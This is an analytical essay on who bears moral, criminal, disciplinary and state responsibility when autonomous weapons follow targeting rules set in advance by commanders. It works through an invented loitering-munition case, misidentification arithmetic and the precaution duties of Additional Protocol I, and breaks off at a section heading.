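# Who answers for an attack when commanders write the targeting rules in advance and a weapon carries them out

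## What does it mean for the responsible human to sit further up the chain of command?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have had simple ones since the early 1980s, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones search for vehicles or soldiers across open country, sometimes with no working radio link to the person who launched them. If such a weapon kills the wrong people, nobody aimed at them, but somebody wrote the rules it followed, often hours earlier and many kilometres away. Lawyers, philosophers and soldiers disagree about whether that person answers for the deaths, and in what sense.

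### Weapons that choose and software that proposes

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, describes how an autonomous weapon attacks. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors register heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore cannot tell in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine works this way because its target profile is anything heavy enough to press the fuse, and the soldier who buried it may have left long before it explodes.

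In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, described two familiar cases to Schneider. The first is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. If more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that selects and shoots at them. The second is a radar-seeking missile, which a pilot fires in the belief that an enemy radar is there. Later in its flight, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it without supervision. Horowitz calls this missile semi-autonomous, a label for weapons meant to hit only what an operator has already selected, but he points out that the radar it finds might be on top of a school.

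A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans, which a person then approves or rejects. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision always comes between their output and the explosion. Project Maven, an American programme, finds and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly checks whether a suspect telephone is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Neither system fires a weapon. An army can use both decision support and autonomous weapons in one operation, with software suggesting where and when to attack and a weapon then attacking on its own.

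### Why "the loop" misleads

People who argue about human control over weapons usually use the image of a loop. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the standard definitions. With a human "in the loop", the system applies force only after a person authorises it. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes. Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, prefers "off-the-loop" for weapons that select and engage with no human input or oversight at the time. DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop* that the loop generally stands for a decision-making process, which leaves the question of what decision is being made.

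In practice, phrases such as "out of the loop" describe a single decision, whether to strike this target now. By that measure, humans are out of the loop with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and hunts for radars, because no one approves its individual strikes. But people write the rules for all of those strikes before launch. Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), which uses the Harpy as an example, describes how they judge that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of radar signatures, and set how close a match must be. After launch, the Harpy searches for signals, compares them with the library, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting.

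Writing the targeting rules in advance does not make the weapon any less autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons said in September 2026 that a system still fits the group's description of an autonomous weapon if people set a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

The phrases can also overstate human control, because a person can be in the loop and contribute almost nothing. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving each strike requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention to spare, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. In his view, an operator who clears machine-generated targets in seconds is only formally approving the machine's judgement.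 He also points out that the British armed forces minister insisted on a human in the loop and, in the same argument, on being able to remove the human when required. By June 2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

One response, the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, is to treat commanders as exercising human control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) class this among the overly permissive attempts to define control. If planning always counts as control, any weapon passes so long as somebody planned its use. People who write targeting rules decide which categories of object may be attacked, but Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell them whether the object in front of the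 sensor is a rocket launcher or an ice-cream van.

### Who decides what

Armies were dividing decisions among several levels of command long before autonomous weapons existed. Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer, writes in The Strategy Bridge that it would be useless to have the president approve every rifle shot and unwise to give a lieutenant nuclear weapons. NATO's procedure for choosing targets, which Sari describes in detail, is a fair example of how armies divide these decisions.

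Political leaders decide what kinds of target forces may attack. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, defines the sets of targets that military staffs may work on. Some sensitive targets need further approval from national capitals or the strategic level before planning goes ahead.

Below them, the operational commander runs the campaign in a region and turns political aims into objectives and guidance. This commander's priorities determine whether, say, air defences or fuel depots come first.

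Planning staff then do most of the targeting work. They look for possible targets, establish what each one is and what it contributes to the enemy, and check that the intelligence is accurate and recent. A formal review covers whether the target is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a force may fire. Later the staff estimate the harm to civilians and weigh it against the military gain. A legal adviser gives an opinion on such questions but does not decide them.

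The responsible human is the planning commander, who approves the plan and is usually far from the engagement. In an ordinary planned strike, the commander approves a particular target, such as a bridge or a headquarters. For an autonomous weapon, the commander approves a set of targeting rules, which are limits set before launch on what the weapon may attack, where, when and under which conditions.

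The launching officer, at the bottom of the chain, activates the weapon under those rules, and autonomy changes this job the most. In an ordinary strike, NATO procedure requires the people about to fire to make a positive identification, confirming by eye or sensor that the object ahead is the one their superiors approved. Even when the target is chosen beforehand, as it is for the F-16 pilot with GPS-guided bombs in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), the surroundings may have changed by the time the pilot flies through them. An autonomous weapon makes the final comparison itself. The launching officer still decides whether to activate it then and there, and may know something the planning commander didn't when approving the rules.

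Two other people, the developer and the official who approves the weapon for use, stand outside this chain. The developer chooses the sensors and determines, through code or training data, what the weapon will identify as an armoured vehicle. The official relies heavily on the developer's tests, as will the commanders who later have to judge whether the weapon is reliable enough for a given task. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that developers can run a fixed system through known scenarios and measure its errors, but a system that keeps learning after deployment may no longer match the one that was certified. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN expert group, says that states should examine whether international law would forbid a weapon's use in some or all circumstances, and should repeat the review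 after any change that significantly affects how it picks targets.

### The brigade example

In an invented case, a brigade commander faces an enemy armoured force. On the advice of planning staff and a lawyer, the commander approves rules for a group of loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. The rules let them attack armoured vehicles inside a marked area for three hours. A captain launches them from 30 km away. Then the radio link drops, so the captain can neither watch the munitions nor call them back. Inside the area and within the three hours, one munition matches a civilian truck to its profile of an armoured vehicle, destroys the truck and kills the people inside.

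The brigade commander is the planning commander here, and the captain is the launching officer. Neither wanted to hit a truck. The commander can say that the rules allowed attacks only on armoured vehicles, and the captain can say that the rules were valid and the launch was correct. The staff drew the area from the intelligence they had, and the official who approved the munition relied on test results. Who is at fault could depend on facts that are not yet established: how much civilian traffic the commander expected, how often the munition had confused trucks with armour in testing, and whether the captain had seen anything that morning that gave reason to delay.

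The case is invented but plausible. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) attributes two attacks in Ukraine to such machines. One killed soldiers near Bakhmut, and the other killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia.

### Four questions about one truck

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things here, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

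Someone is morally to blame if they acted wrongly and deserve reproach for it. This depends on what they knew or should have foreseen, and on whether they had a real chance to act otherwise. If the brigade commander knew that families were fleeing along the road through the marked area and approved the rules anyway, most people would blame the commander, whatever a court later decided. If nobody could have foreseen the truck, the commander may deserve little blame, though the deaths are just as terrible.

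Criminal guilt is narrower, because a court has to find that a particular person committed a defined offence with the state of mind it requires. An honest mistake about a truck will often not meet that requirement. Prosecutors have two main routes, direct criminal liability and command responsibility. Direct criminal liability is guilt for a crime that a person commits, orders or helps to commit. Command responsibility, in its legal sense, is the guilt of a superior who failed to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates.

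Military discipline covers conduct that no prosecutor would charge. Michelson, in The Strategy Bridge, describes the formal investigations that American forces open after civilian deaths, friendly fire or the grounding of a ship. Investigators, who have legal counsel and can call on technical experts, try to establish whether the cause was a leader's poor decision, bad training, faulty equipment or bad luck. The case may end in criminal charges, a commander's removal, changes to the equipment or exoneration. The brigade commander could be removed from command over a carelessly drawn map without having committed a crime.

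State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for breaches of international law by its armed forces and to make reparation for them. If the attack on the truck broke the law of war, the state owes reparation even if no one has identified a guilty officer and the fault is spread across a staff, a test range and a software team. State responsibility requires a breach, so the state may owe nothing under it for an attack that went wrong but was lawful given everything the planners could know.

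There are two opposed claims about cases like the truck. The first is that the commander always answers for what the command does, whoever or whatever carried it out. Michelson takes this view and quotes US Army Regulation 600-20, under which commanders are responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". He imagines an AI-enabled helicopter that kills dozens of civilians by mistake, then remarks that if the helicopter were a crewed gunship, the story would roughly match the American airstrike of October 2015 on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The comparison is fair as a point about institutions, since the same investigators would turn up in either case. But the gunship had a crew whose choices they could examine, and the munition over the marked area had none. The regulation also does little to establish guilt or blame,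 because it applies equally to careful and reckless commanders.

The second claim is that distance and automation leave nobody who can answer for an attack, because the people near the strike did not choose the target and those who chose the rules did not foresee the strike. This is usually called a responsibility gap, meaning that someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a related argument about the law: because it governs human decisions, it fails to capture targeting without human intervention. Carey's Lieber Institute article starts from the same gap but attributes it to looking for responsibility in the wrong place. Commanders choose what the weapon may do and where, so an investigator can ask whether they classified the area correctly and whether the weapon had legitimately passed certification.

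## How do rules written in advance steer a weapon?

A commander who calls for artillery fire decides where and when the shells should land. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British disarmament group Article 36, describes an autonomous weapon as applying force to a "what" instead.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to keep enemy armour from reaching a river crossing before dawn. Armies call this the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose that helps subordinates decide what to do when the plan breaks down. A munition cannot act on a purpose, so the staff have to replace the purpose with limits that a sensor, a clock or a satellite-navigation receiver can check.

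*Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the American military lawyers Cherry and Johnson, compares an autonomous system to a platoon of Marines. The platoon chooses how to carry out its mission but stays within the rules of engagement and its standing orders, much as the machine stays within its programmed parameters. The comparison works for the limits but less well for the intent, because the Marines, unlike the machine, know what the mission is for.

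### Seven limits and who sets them

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy gives extensive guidance on developing and testing autonomous weapons but little on using them. Deveraux proposes a checklist for planning staffs that covers flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. A full set of targeting rules needs seven limits.

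The first is the target class, the kind of object the weapon may attack. Developers build the target profiles, national policy may rule some of them out, and the planning commander chooses among the rest. The commander then knows roughly what the enemy drives, but not which vehicles will be on the road. Some classes are easy to tell apart. The American CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed and fired a torpedo at passing submarines, was designed to ignore surface ships. On land, profiles often describe targets indirectly. Deveraux imagines munitions above an enemy supply road that attack only if they identify a fuel transporter or if three or more vehicles are present, and three buses evacuating a town would meet the second condition.

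Planning staff draw the search area and the commander approves it, relying on intelligence, which may be hours old, about enemy positions and civilian movement. That intelligence is much easier to get right for a small area. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American gunners fired shells that each released two submunitions, and each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across for vehicles to strike. If the gunners had aimed at an armoured unit, they could be fairly sure what else was in a circle that size. It is harder to be sure with a loitering munition, which may search many square kilometres.

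The operation usually determines how long attacks are allowed. The commander might allow them only while friendly aircraft are exposed, and the launching officer then decides when that period begins. Both rely on a forecast. The US Navy faced this problem in the 1980s with an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk missile, which it never fired at an enemy. Because an enemy ship could sail some distance while the missile was in the air, the missile had to search the whole area the ship might have reached.

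A munition that dives into its target can attack only once, so the number launched limits the number of attacks. Commanders set that number from an estimate of enemy strength, which may be wrong. If the staff expect ten armoured vehicles and the captain launches thirty munitions, up to twenty munitions will still be searching after the last armoured vehicle is gone.

Recognition software scores how well an object fits the profile, and the weapon attacks only if the score reaches a threshold, the required confidence. A higher threshold means fewer mistaken attacks but more missed targets. Developers measure this trade-off in tests, and either they or the planners choose the threshold. They know how the software performed in tests, but can only estimate how it will perform with the roads, weather and vehicles at the site of an attack. Deveraux would accept less certainty when the enemy is overrunning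 a position than in a preplanned area where civilians may be present.

Conditions for aborting must also be ones that a sensor or a clock can detect. A munition could break off when a vehicle crosses the boundary or time runs out, as the Harpy does when a radar goes silent. Developers determine which conditions are available, and planners choose among them by guessing how an attack might go wrong. While the radio link holds, the launching officer can also call off an attack for a reason the rules don't cover.

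The last limit governs what the weapon does when that link fails. It can finish an attack that a person has already ordered, stop, or go on searching by itself. Finishing the attack is routine in Ukraine. An operator picks the target, and software tracks it through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the signal, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and still hit the Russian tank its operator had chosen.

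American policy appears to favour stopping, but leaves some room. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. Deveraux takes the directive to mean that a weapon that needs new guidance and cannot get it must destroy itself or return to base. But that requirement applies when the weapon cannot finish within its limits, and losing the link does not by itself put it outside them. The munitions in the brigade example were still inside the marked area and the three hours when their link dropped, so under this wording they could carry on.

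Sometimes a weapon's designers determine whether commanders can order it to wait for instructions. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antenna for reaching an operator, Hindustan Times reports. The people planning its flight therefore could not have included such an order. Its operators sent it towards a petrol station 14 km from the front, and its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise.

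A commander can also leave a limit unset without noticing. The rules in the brigade example covered target class, area and duration. If nobody on the staff set the other four limits, the munitions used the developer's defaults.

A military also has to decide how senior the approving commander should be. Deveraux suggests that a division or joint task force should control weapons sent deep into enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones, as American forces already do with some missiles and scatterable mines. Deveraux thinks reserving the decision for the defence secretary would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. Either choice has a drawback, since a higher headquarters knows more about the campaign but probably less about what is happening on the road.

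### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air defence units have long worked under orders that fix in advance when they may fire. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, sets out the three levels in Blaze Media. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

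According to the US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), authority over this weapons control status in American forces lies with the area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a theatre, or with a qualified regional or sector commander. They can delegate that authority to tactical units. Crews keep the right of self-defence whatever the status.

Thibeau argues that autonomous weapons need nothing fundamentally new. Soldiers do not ask permission for each shot, because the commander has already made the controlling judgement by setting the weapons control status. The same commander could set a status for a machine, based on how hard it is to tell targets from civilians there. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian shipping and large, distinctive warships, Thibeau would allow weapons tight or even weapons free. In central Tehran, the machine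 would be on weapons hold and a person would authorise every attack. Thibeau adds that the commander would answer for the consequences, as with a human crew. Whether moral responsibility carries over so easily is disputed.

Machines already follow rules written in advance to some degree. According to CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, at least 30 states had defensive systems by 2015 with supervised autonomous modes for attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle.

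The main reply is that a control status gives people permission to fire, which they can decline to use. A crew on weapons free might see an aircraft descending steadily towards a civilian airport and hold fire, even though nobody has identified it as friendly. The commander who set the status did not have to foresee that aircraft. An autonomous weapon given the same rule attacks whenever a sensor reading fits the target profile and no abort condition applies.

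Deveraux doubts that the crew adds as much as this reply assumes. Operators of defensive systems may have only seconds to intervene, and they may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Deveraux cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such teams to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the human as the body. Defensive systems with human supervisors have killed friendly forces and civilians in several well-known incidents.

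That argument is good for missile defence, where no one could react in time anyway, but weaker for a munition that circles a road for three hours. Someone watching the video might well have had time to recognise a civilian truck, but the radio link had failed, so the munition attacked without that person's involvement. Air defence also has identification procedures that road traffic lacks. The defence zone around an American air base, for example, has set procedures for entering, leaving and telling friend from foe.

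The older practice shows that commanders can reasonably decide in advance when others may fire, but not that a machine can replace the crew wherever commanders have used such orders. Thibeau in effect concedes much of this by limiting the permissive settings to easy environments. How easy an environment is depends on the weapon's accuracy and, more than most people expect, on how many civilians are present.

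### The same weapon with more traffic

In an invented example, the marked area holds 10 military vehicles and 200 civilian ones, and the weapon examines each of them once. It recognises 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. There are enough munitions to attack everything flagged.

The weapon attacks 9 of the 10 military vehicles (90%) and 4 of the 200 civilian vehicles (2%), so 4 of its 13 attacks (31%) are on civilian vehicles. The 2% is a share of the civilian vehicles, which outnumber the military ones twenty to one. A commander who heard "2% error rate" might have taken it as a share of attacks and expected about one in fifty to go wrong.

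The commander could instead choose a quieter place with only 10 civilian vehicles, or leave the weapon over the original road long enough for 400 civilian vehicles to pass through while the same 10 military vehicles remain there.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Expected attacks on military vehicles | Expected attacks on civilian vehicles | Share of attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
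| 200 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 400 | 9 | 8 | 47% |

The weapon is the same in every row. For M military and C civilian vehicles, the share of attacks that fall on civilians is 0.02C ÷ (0.02C + 0.9M). The developer supplied the two rates, 0.02 for civilian vehicles and 0.9 for military ones. The commander determines C and M, and therefore the expected harm, by choosing the place and time. M matters as much as C, because if the armoured unit leaves before the weapon arrives, M is zero and every attack mistakenly falls on civilians.

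These are averages over many launches. If the errors are independent, about 18% of launches would hit at least one civilian vehicle even in the quiet area, and about 98% would in an area with 200 civilian vehicles.

A cap of five attacks would cut the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from 4 to about 1.5 if the weapon met its targets in random order, but 31% of the attacks would still be on civilian vehicles. A higher confidence threshold would lower that share. If a stricter setting recognised only 70% of the military vehicles and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the civilian ones, the weapon would attack 7 military vehicles and 1 civilian one, so one attack in eight would be a mistake. It would also miss three military vehicles instead of one.

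Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The ICRC warns that trucks carrying fleeing civilians could easily trigger a weapon meant to strike similar utility trucks used by enemy soldiers. In a district where most families drive that model, the false-alarm rate could be far above 2%, whatever the tests found. A truck that passes under the sensor several times may also give the weapon several chances to misidentify it.

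The Pentagon faced this problem with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small powered munition that the US Air Force and Army developed in the years after the Cold War to search a wide area for mobile ground targets. It tested successfully, but Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, says Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. Deveraux thinks better AI and cheap drones have since changed that trade-off. Better recognition would lower the 2%, but a cheaper weapon makes it easier to cover more roads for longer.

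### What the rules cannot settle in advance

Better sensors and traffic counts would make the estimate more accurate, but some facts that determine whether an attack is acceptable do not exist yet when the commander approves the rules.

One is surrender. The ICRC points out that soldiers have no single agreed way to do it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Deveraux expects technology to handle this eventually and notes that armies can avoid much of the problem by not targeting soldiers on foot. Even Sparrow, a prominent critic of these weapons, accepts that surrender seldom comes up in some roles. A ban on targeting people directly would therefore help a good deal, though tank crews sometimes climb out to surrender.

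Rules for wounded fighters are harder to write. A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, and may then lie unconscious, crawl towards the enemy for help or wave incoherently in pain. A rule against attacking people who lie still would protect some of them, but it would also protect a motionless sniper.

Civilians may arrive after the launch. The commander can ask for a traffic forecast, but a rumour or a bombardment in the next town can fill an empty road within an hour. Vehicles already in the area can also change status. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops to the front. It is a military target only while the army uses it that way. If the soldiers get out and the owner drives home, the vehicle still fits the target profile. The law of war requires attackers to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the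 target is civilian, but an officer who has no link to the weapon after launch may never find out.

The enemy will try to work out the rules. According to Homeland Security News Wire, camouflage, decoys and electronic warfare can all distort what an AI system observes. An attack on a decoy wastes a munition, and if the decoy is beside a clinic, the attack could also kill people. An enemy who learns that the munitions attack only tracked vehicles can move ammunition in civilian trucks, which may tempt the next commander to widen the target class. Staff can plan for tricks they have seen before. A human crew that falls for a new one may grow suspicious the second time, but munitions with a fixed profile can keep repeating the mistake until their time runs out.

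## What does the law of war require of those who plan an attack?

The main rules for planners are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. In a reply to Human Rights Watch's case against autonomous weapons, however, Schmitt (2013), a former US Air Force lawyer, treats Article 57 as customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

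The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that this duty covers troop movements and other preparations as well as attacks. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" have three further duties. They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if the facts turn out to be different, and must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. The brigade commander could probably have skipped the warning, because it would also have prompted the enemy armour to leave the road.

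### Verifying a target nobody has seen

The duty to verify follows from the principle of distinction, under which attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test by its nature, but a hotel meets it only while troops are using it. The ICRC thinks commanders can judge tanks in advance with some confidence because a tank's status is fairly stable, but it considers doing the same for hotels difficult if not impossible.

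Armoured vehicles were therefore a sound target class for the brigade commander to approve. How much the staff had to find out about the road depends on what was "feasible", usually defined as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. According to Quéguiner, attackers do not have to be right every time or own the best reconnaissance equipment, but they must use the most effective means reasonably available and look for more information if they are in doubt. He criticises American strikes in Iraq in 2003 on buildings where a senior figure seemed to be present, because the attackers did not know for certain who it was.

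Schmitt applies the same duty to autonomous weapons. Commanders may not rely on the weapon's own sensors if another source would measurably improve identification and they could feasibly use it. They might, for example, send a reconnaissance drone to narrow down where the enemy is. They need not do so if the drone has more valuable work elsewhere or the flight would be too risky. Quéguiner notes that attackers must also update their information if time passes between the decision and the attack. If the brigade had a spare drone and nobody flew it over the road before the launch, the staff probably breached the duty to verify. If no drone was available and they used the best intelligence they had, they probably met it.

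A related rule forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks that nobody has directed at a specific military objective. In an ICRC example close to the brigade's, a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier, and the attack is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. With the error rates used earlier, planners would expect the weapon to hit four civilian vehicles on a road carrying 200, which looks like a clear breach. On the quiet road with 10 civilian vehicles, about one launch in five would hit at least one. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that makes a mistaken strike "reasonably expected".

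Schmitt asks instead how much doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Like Deveraux, he would accept more doubt in heavy fighting than in a calm area. He argues that operators must therefore be able to adjust the required confidence to the circumstances, and that an attack is indiscriminate if they set it so low that the weapon strikes when a reasonable attacker would hesitate. If the brigade used the developer's default, someone who had never seen the road decided how much doubt was acceptable there.

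### Choosing the weapon and the moment

The second duty covers timing, location and tactics as well as the choice of weapon. During the Second World War, the Allies bombed factories in occupied territory when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs falling short or long would land in the river. Quéguiner, who gives both examples, concludes that an army need not buy the most precise weapons on the market but must use those it already has when it practically can. He acknowledges that most legal writers disagreed and left the choice of weapon to the commander.

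Schmitt considers this duty the main legal limit on autonomous weapons. If a weapon under human control would do less harm to civilians, be at least as likely to succeed, and not put its operator at significant risk, the commander must use it instead of an autonomous one. By the same reasoning, a commander may have to choose the autonomous weapon when it is more accurate.

The ICRC adds that commanders cannot use a weapon's autonomy as an excuse. The law may require them to use a slower weapon if that is feasible and would let a person step in to prevent civilian harm. A technical feature such as automatic deactivation does not satisfy the duty by itself.

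The brigade commander chose munitions with a radio link, which counts in the commander's favour, though less so if the staff expected jamming. The commander could also have taken simpler precautions: allowing one hour instead of three, launching when the road was quieter, or ordering the munitions to stop if the link failed. Each would have given the enemy armour a better chance of getting through, and a commander may reject a precaution for that reason after weighing it. But a commander who never considered what the munitions would do without a link has not done that weighing. If that is what happened, it is probably the clearest breach in the case.

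### Weighing harm against advantage

The third duty rests on the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both sides of the comparison are forecasts. In Schmitt's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths, but the strike kills fifteen. The attacker has not broken the rule, as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

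The law does not specify how much civilian harm is acceptable in order to destroy a tank. The military advantage also depends on the situation, since destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far behind the front. Schmitt thought in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess this well in the near future. He suggested that a person could instead set the maximum civilian harm acceptable for a given type of target, keep that limit very conservative, and revise it as the campaign changed. Software might then allow somewhat more harm when it found a concentration of tanks. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that several states and experts reject such schemes because they believe that deciding whether harm is "excessive" requires a human value judgement that no formula can replace.

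Proportionality usually concerns people near a lawful target. In the brigade example, the civilians were inside the vehicle that the munition struck, and it is not obvious which rule covers them. Quéguiner counts victims of mistaken identification among collateral casualties, which would put them into the proportionality comparison. The ICRC treats foreseeable misidentification as a question of indiscriminate attack. On the busy road, a commander defending a river crossing could argue under proportionality that destroying nine armoured vehicles justified the expected loss of four civilian ones. If the attack was indiscriminate, military advantage could not excuse it.

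Planners also have to decide which strikes to weigh together. *The reservations to the Protocols additional to the Geneva Conventions* (Gaudreau, 2003) lists ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, that count the advantage expected from an attack "considered as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a single aim, such as a group of loitering munitions attacking radars to break an air-defence system. Otherwise it would weigh each strike separately. The brigade's munitions were sent against one armoured force on its way to one crossing, so the commander could probably weigh their strikes together. The commander very likely met the duty on the quiet road, but whether the commander met it on the busy road is open to dispute.

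### Calling off the attack

In Quéguiner's reading, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack binds everyone from the planners to the people who carry it out. On 14 April 1999, after several attacks on a convoy in Yugoslavia, NATO planners began to doubt that the convoy was military. They paused the attacks for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and ended the attacks when they heard that there were civilian vehicles in the convoy. A pilot in the same campaign had already released a weapon at a radar when he noticed a church nearby, and he steered the weapon into some woods. Quéguiner concludes that instructions issued before an attack can never be final. The ICRC likewise says that such instructions are not a sufficient precaution on their own.

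After the radio link dropped, nobody could have steered the brigade's munition into the woods. Britain's declaration on the duty to cancel an attack, which Gaudreau quotes, limits that duty to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel. France's declaration requires only due diligence, judged on the information available to the person deciding. By either standard, the captain did nothing wrong after the link dropped. If the captain had seen families on the road earlier, the duty would have applied while there was still time to hold the launch or recall the munitions.

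States disagree on whether this duty allows a commander to use a weapon that nobody will be able to stop. Some infer from it that a person must supervise an autonomous weapon throughout. Others reply, according to Boulanin and colleagues, that such a rule could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. The reply has some force, but more for a short flight towards a target that someone has already picked than for a three-hour search of a road.

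### What counts as one attack?

Most of these duties apply to an "attack", so what they require depends on what that word covers. Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but doesn't specify when one begins or ends. The brigade's launch could be a single attack, in which case the planning commander can carry out the duties beforehand. But if each munition's dive is a separate attack, it seems that someone or something must judge each one anew.

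The case for treating the launch as the start of the attack is that the law imposes its duties on people, and the launch is the last thing a person does. Schmitt does not say when an attack begins, but in his argument the legal judgement belongs to the person who deploys the weapon. A person programs it and decides to use it in a particular setting. Anyone who launches it where excessive harm is likely has broken the rule, even though the machine selects the targets. The law on mines is a precedent. A 1996 protocol requires soldiers to judge the location when they place a mine, and nobody expects a new legal assessment each time a vehicle approaches. Treating the launch as the start also helps investigators identify who had to decide and when.

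The case for treating each strike as the attack is that violence reaches someone only when a munition hits. The definition of a military objective refers to circumstances at the time, and on a public road those may change several times in three hours. Letting planners decide how large an attack is also creates a danger. If a three-hour patrol over one road is a single attack, a month-long patrol over a province could be one too, though the commander would know far less about what the weapon might hit. The protocol already forbids bombarding separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. *Operationalising human control*, an article in the military journal Grounded Curiosity, argues on similar grounds that earlier human input cannot replace control at the point of use.

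However, the strike reading does not necessarily lead to more human control. Some states treat whether a machine can make these assessments as a technical question, and if it can, software could judge each strike. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States said at the 2025 UN talks that human control is not in itself a requirement of the law of war. Britain accepted the point but said that such control is essential for complying with the law in context. In a 2019 paper, the United States suggested that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, in which case some of the duties might not apply until after the last human decision.

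The ICRC combines the two readings. It treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Only people can make the legal judgement, and activation is their last sure chance to make it. They therefore have to assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period of the weapon's use, and account for any changes they could reasonably foresee. The judgement must fit the particular place and time, so the ICRC wants tight limits on both.

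This is probably the most workable of the three positions. It leaves the judgement to a person, and it removes the advantage of calling a long patrol one attack, because each additional road or hour adds possible strikes that the commander must assess. Its weakness is the requirement that "any and all possible strikes" comply. No weapon could meet that requirement if it were taken literally, since even an ordinary artillery shell may go astray. The requirement is reasonable only if it is limited to strikes that a competent planner could foresee.

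Under the ICRC's reading, the brigade commander had to consider before launch what would happen if a civilian truck drove into the area, and could not leave that question to the munition or to a captain who might lose the link.

### How far up the duties reach

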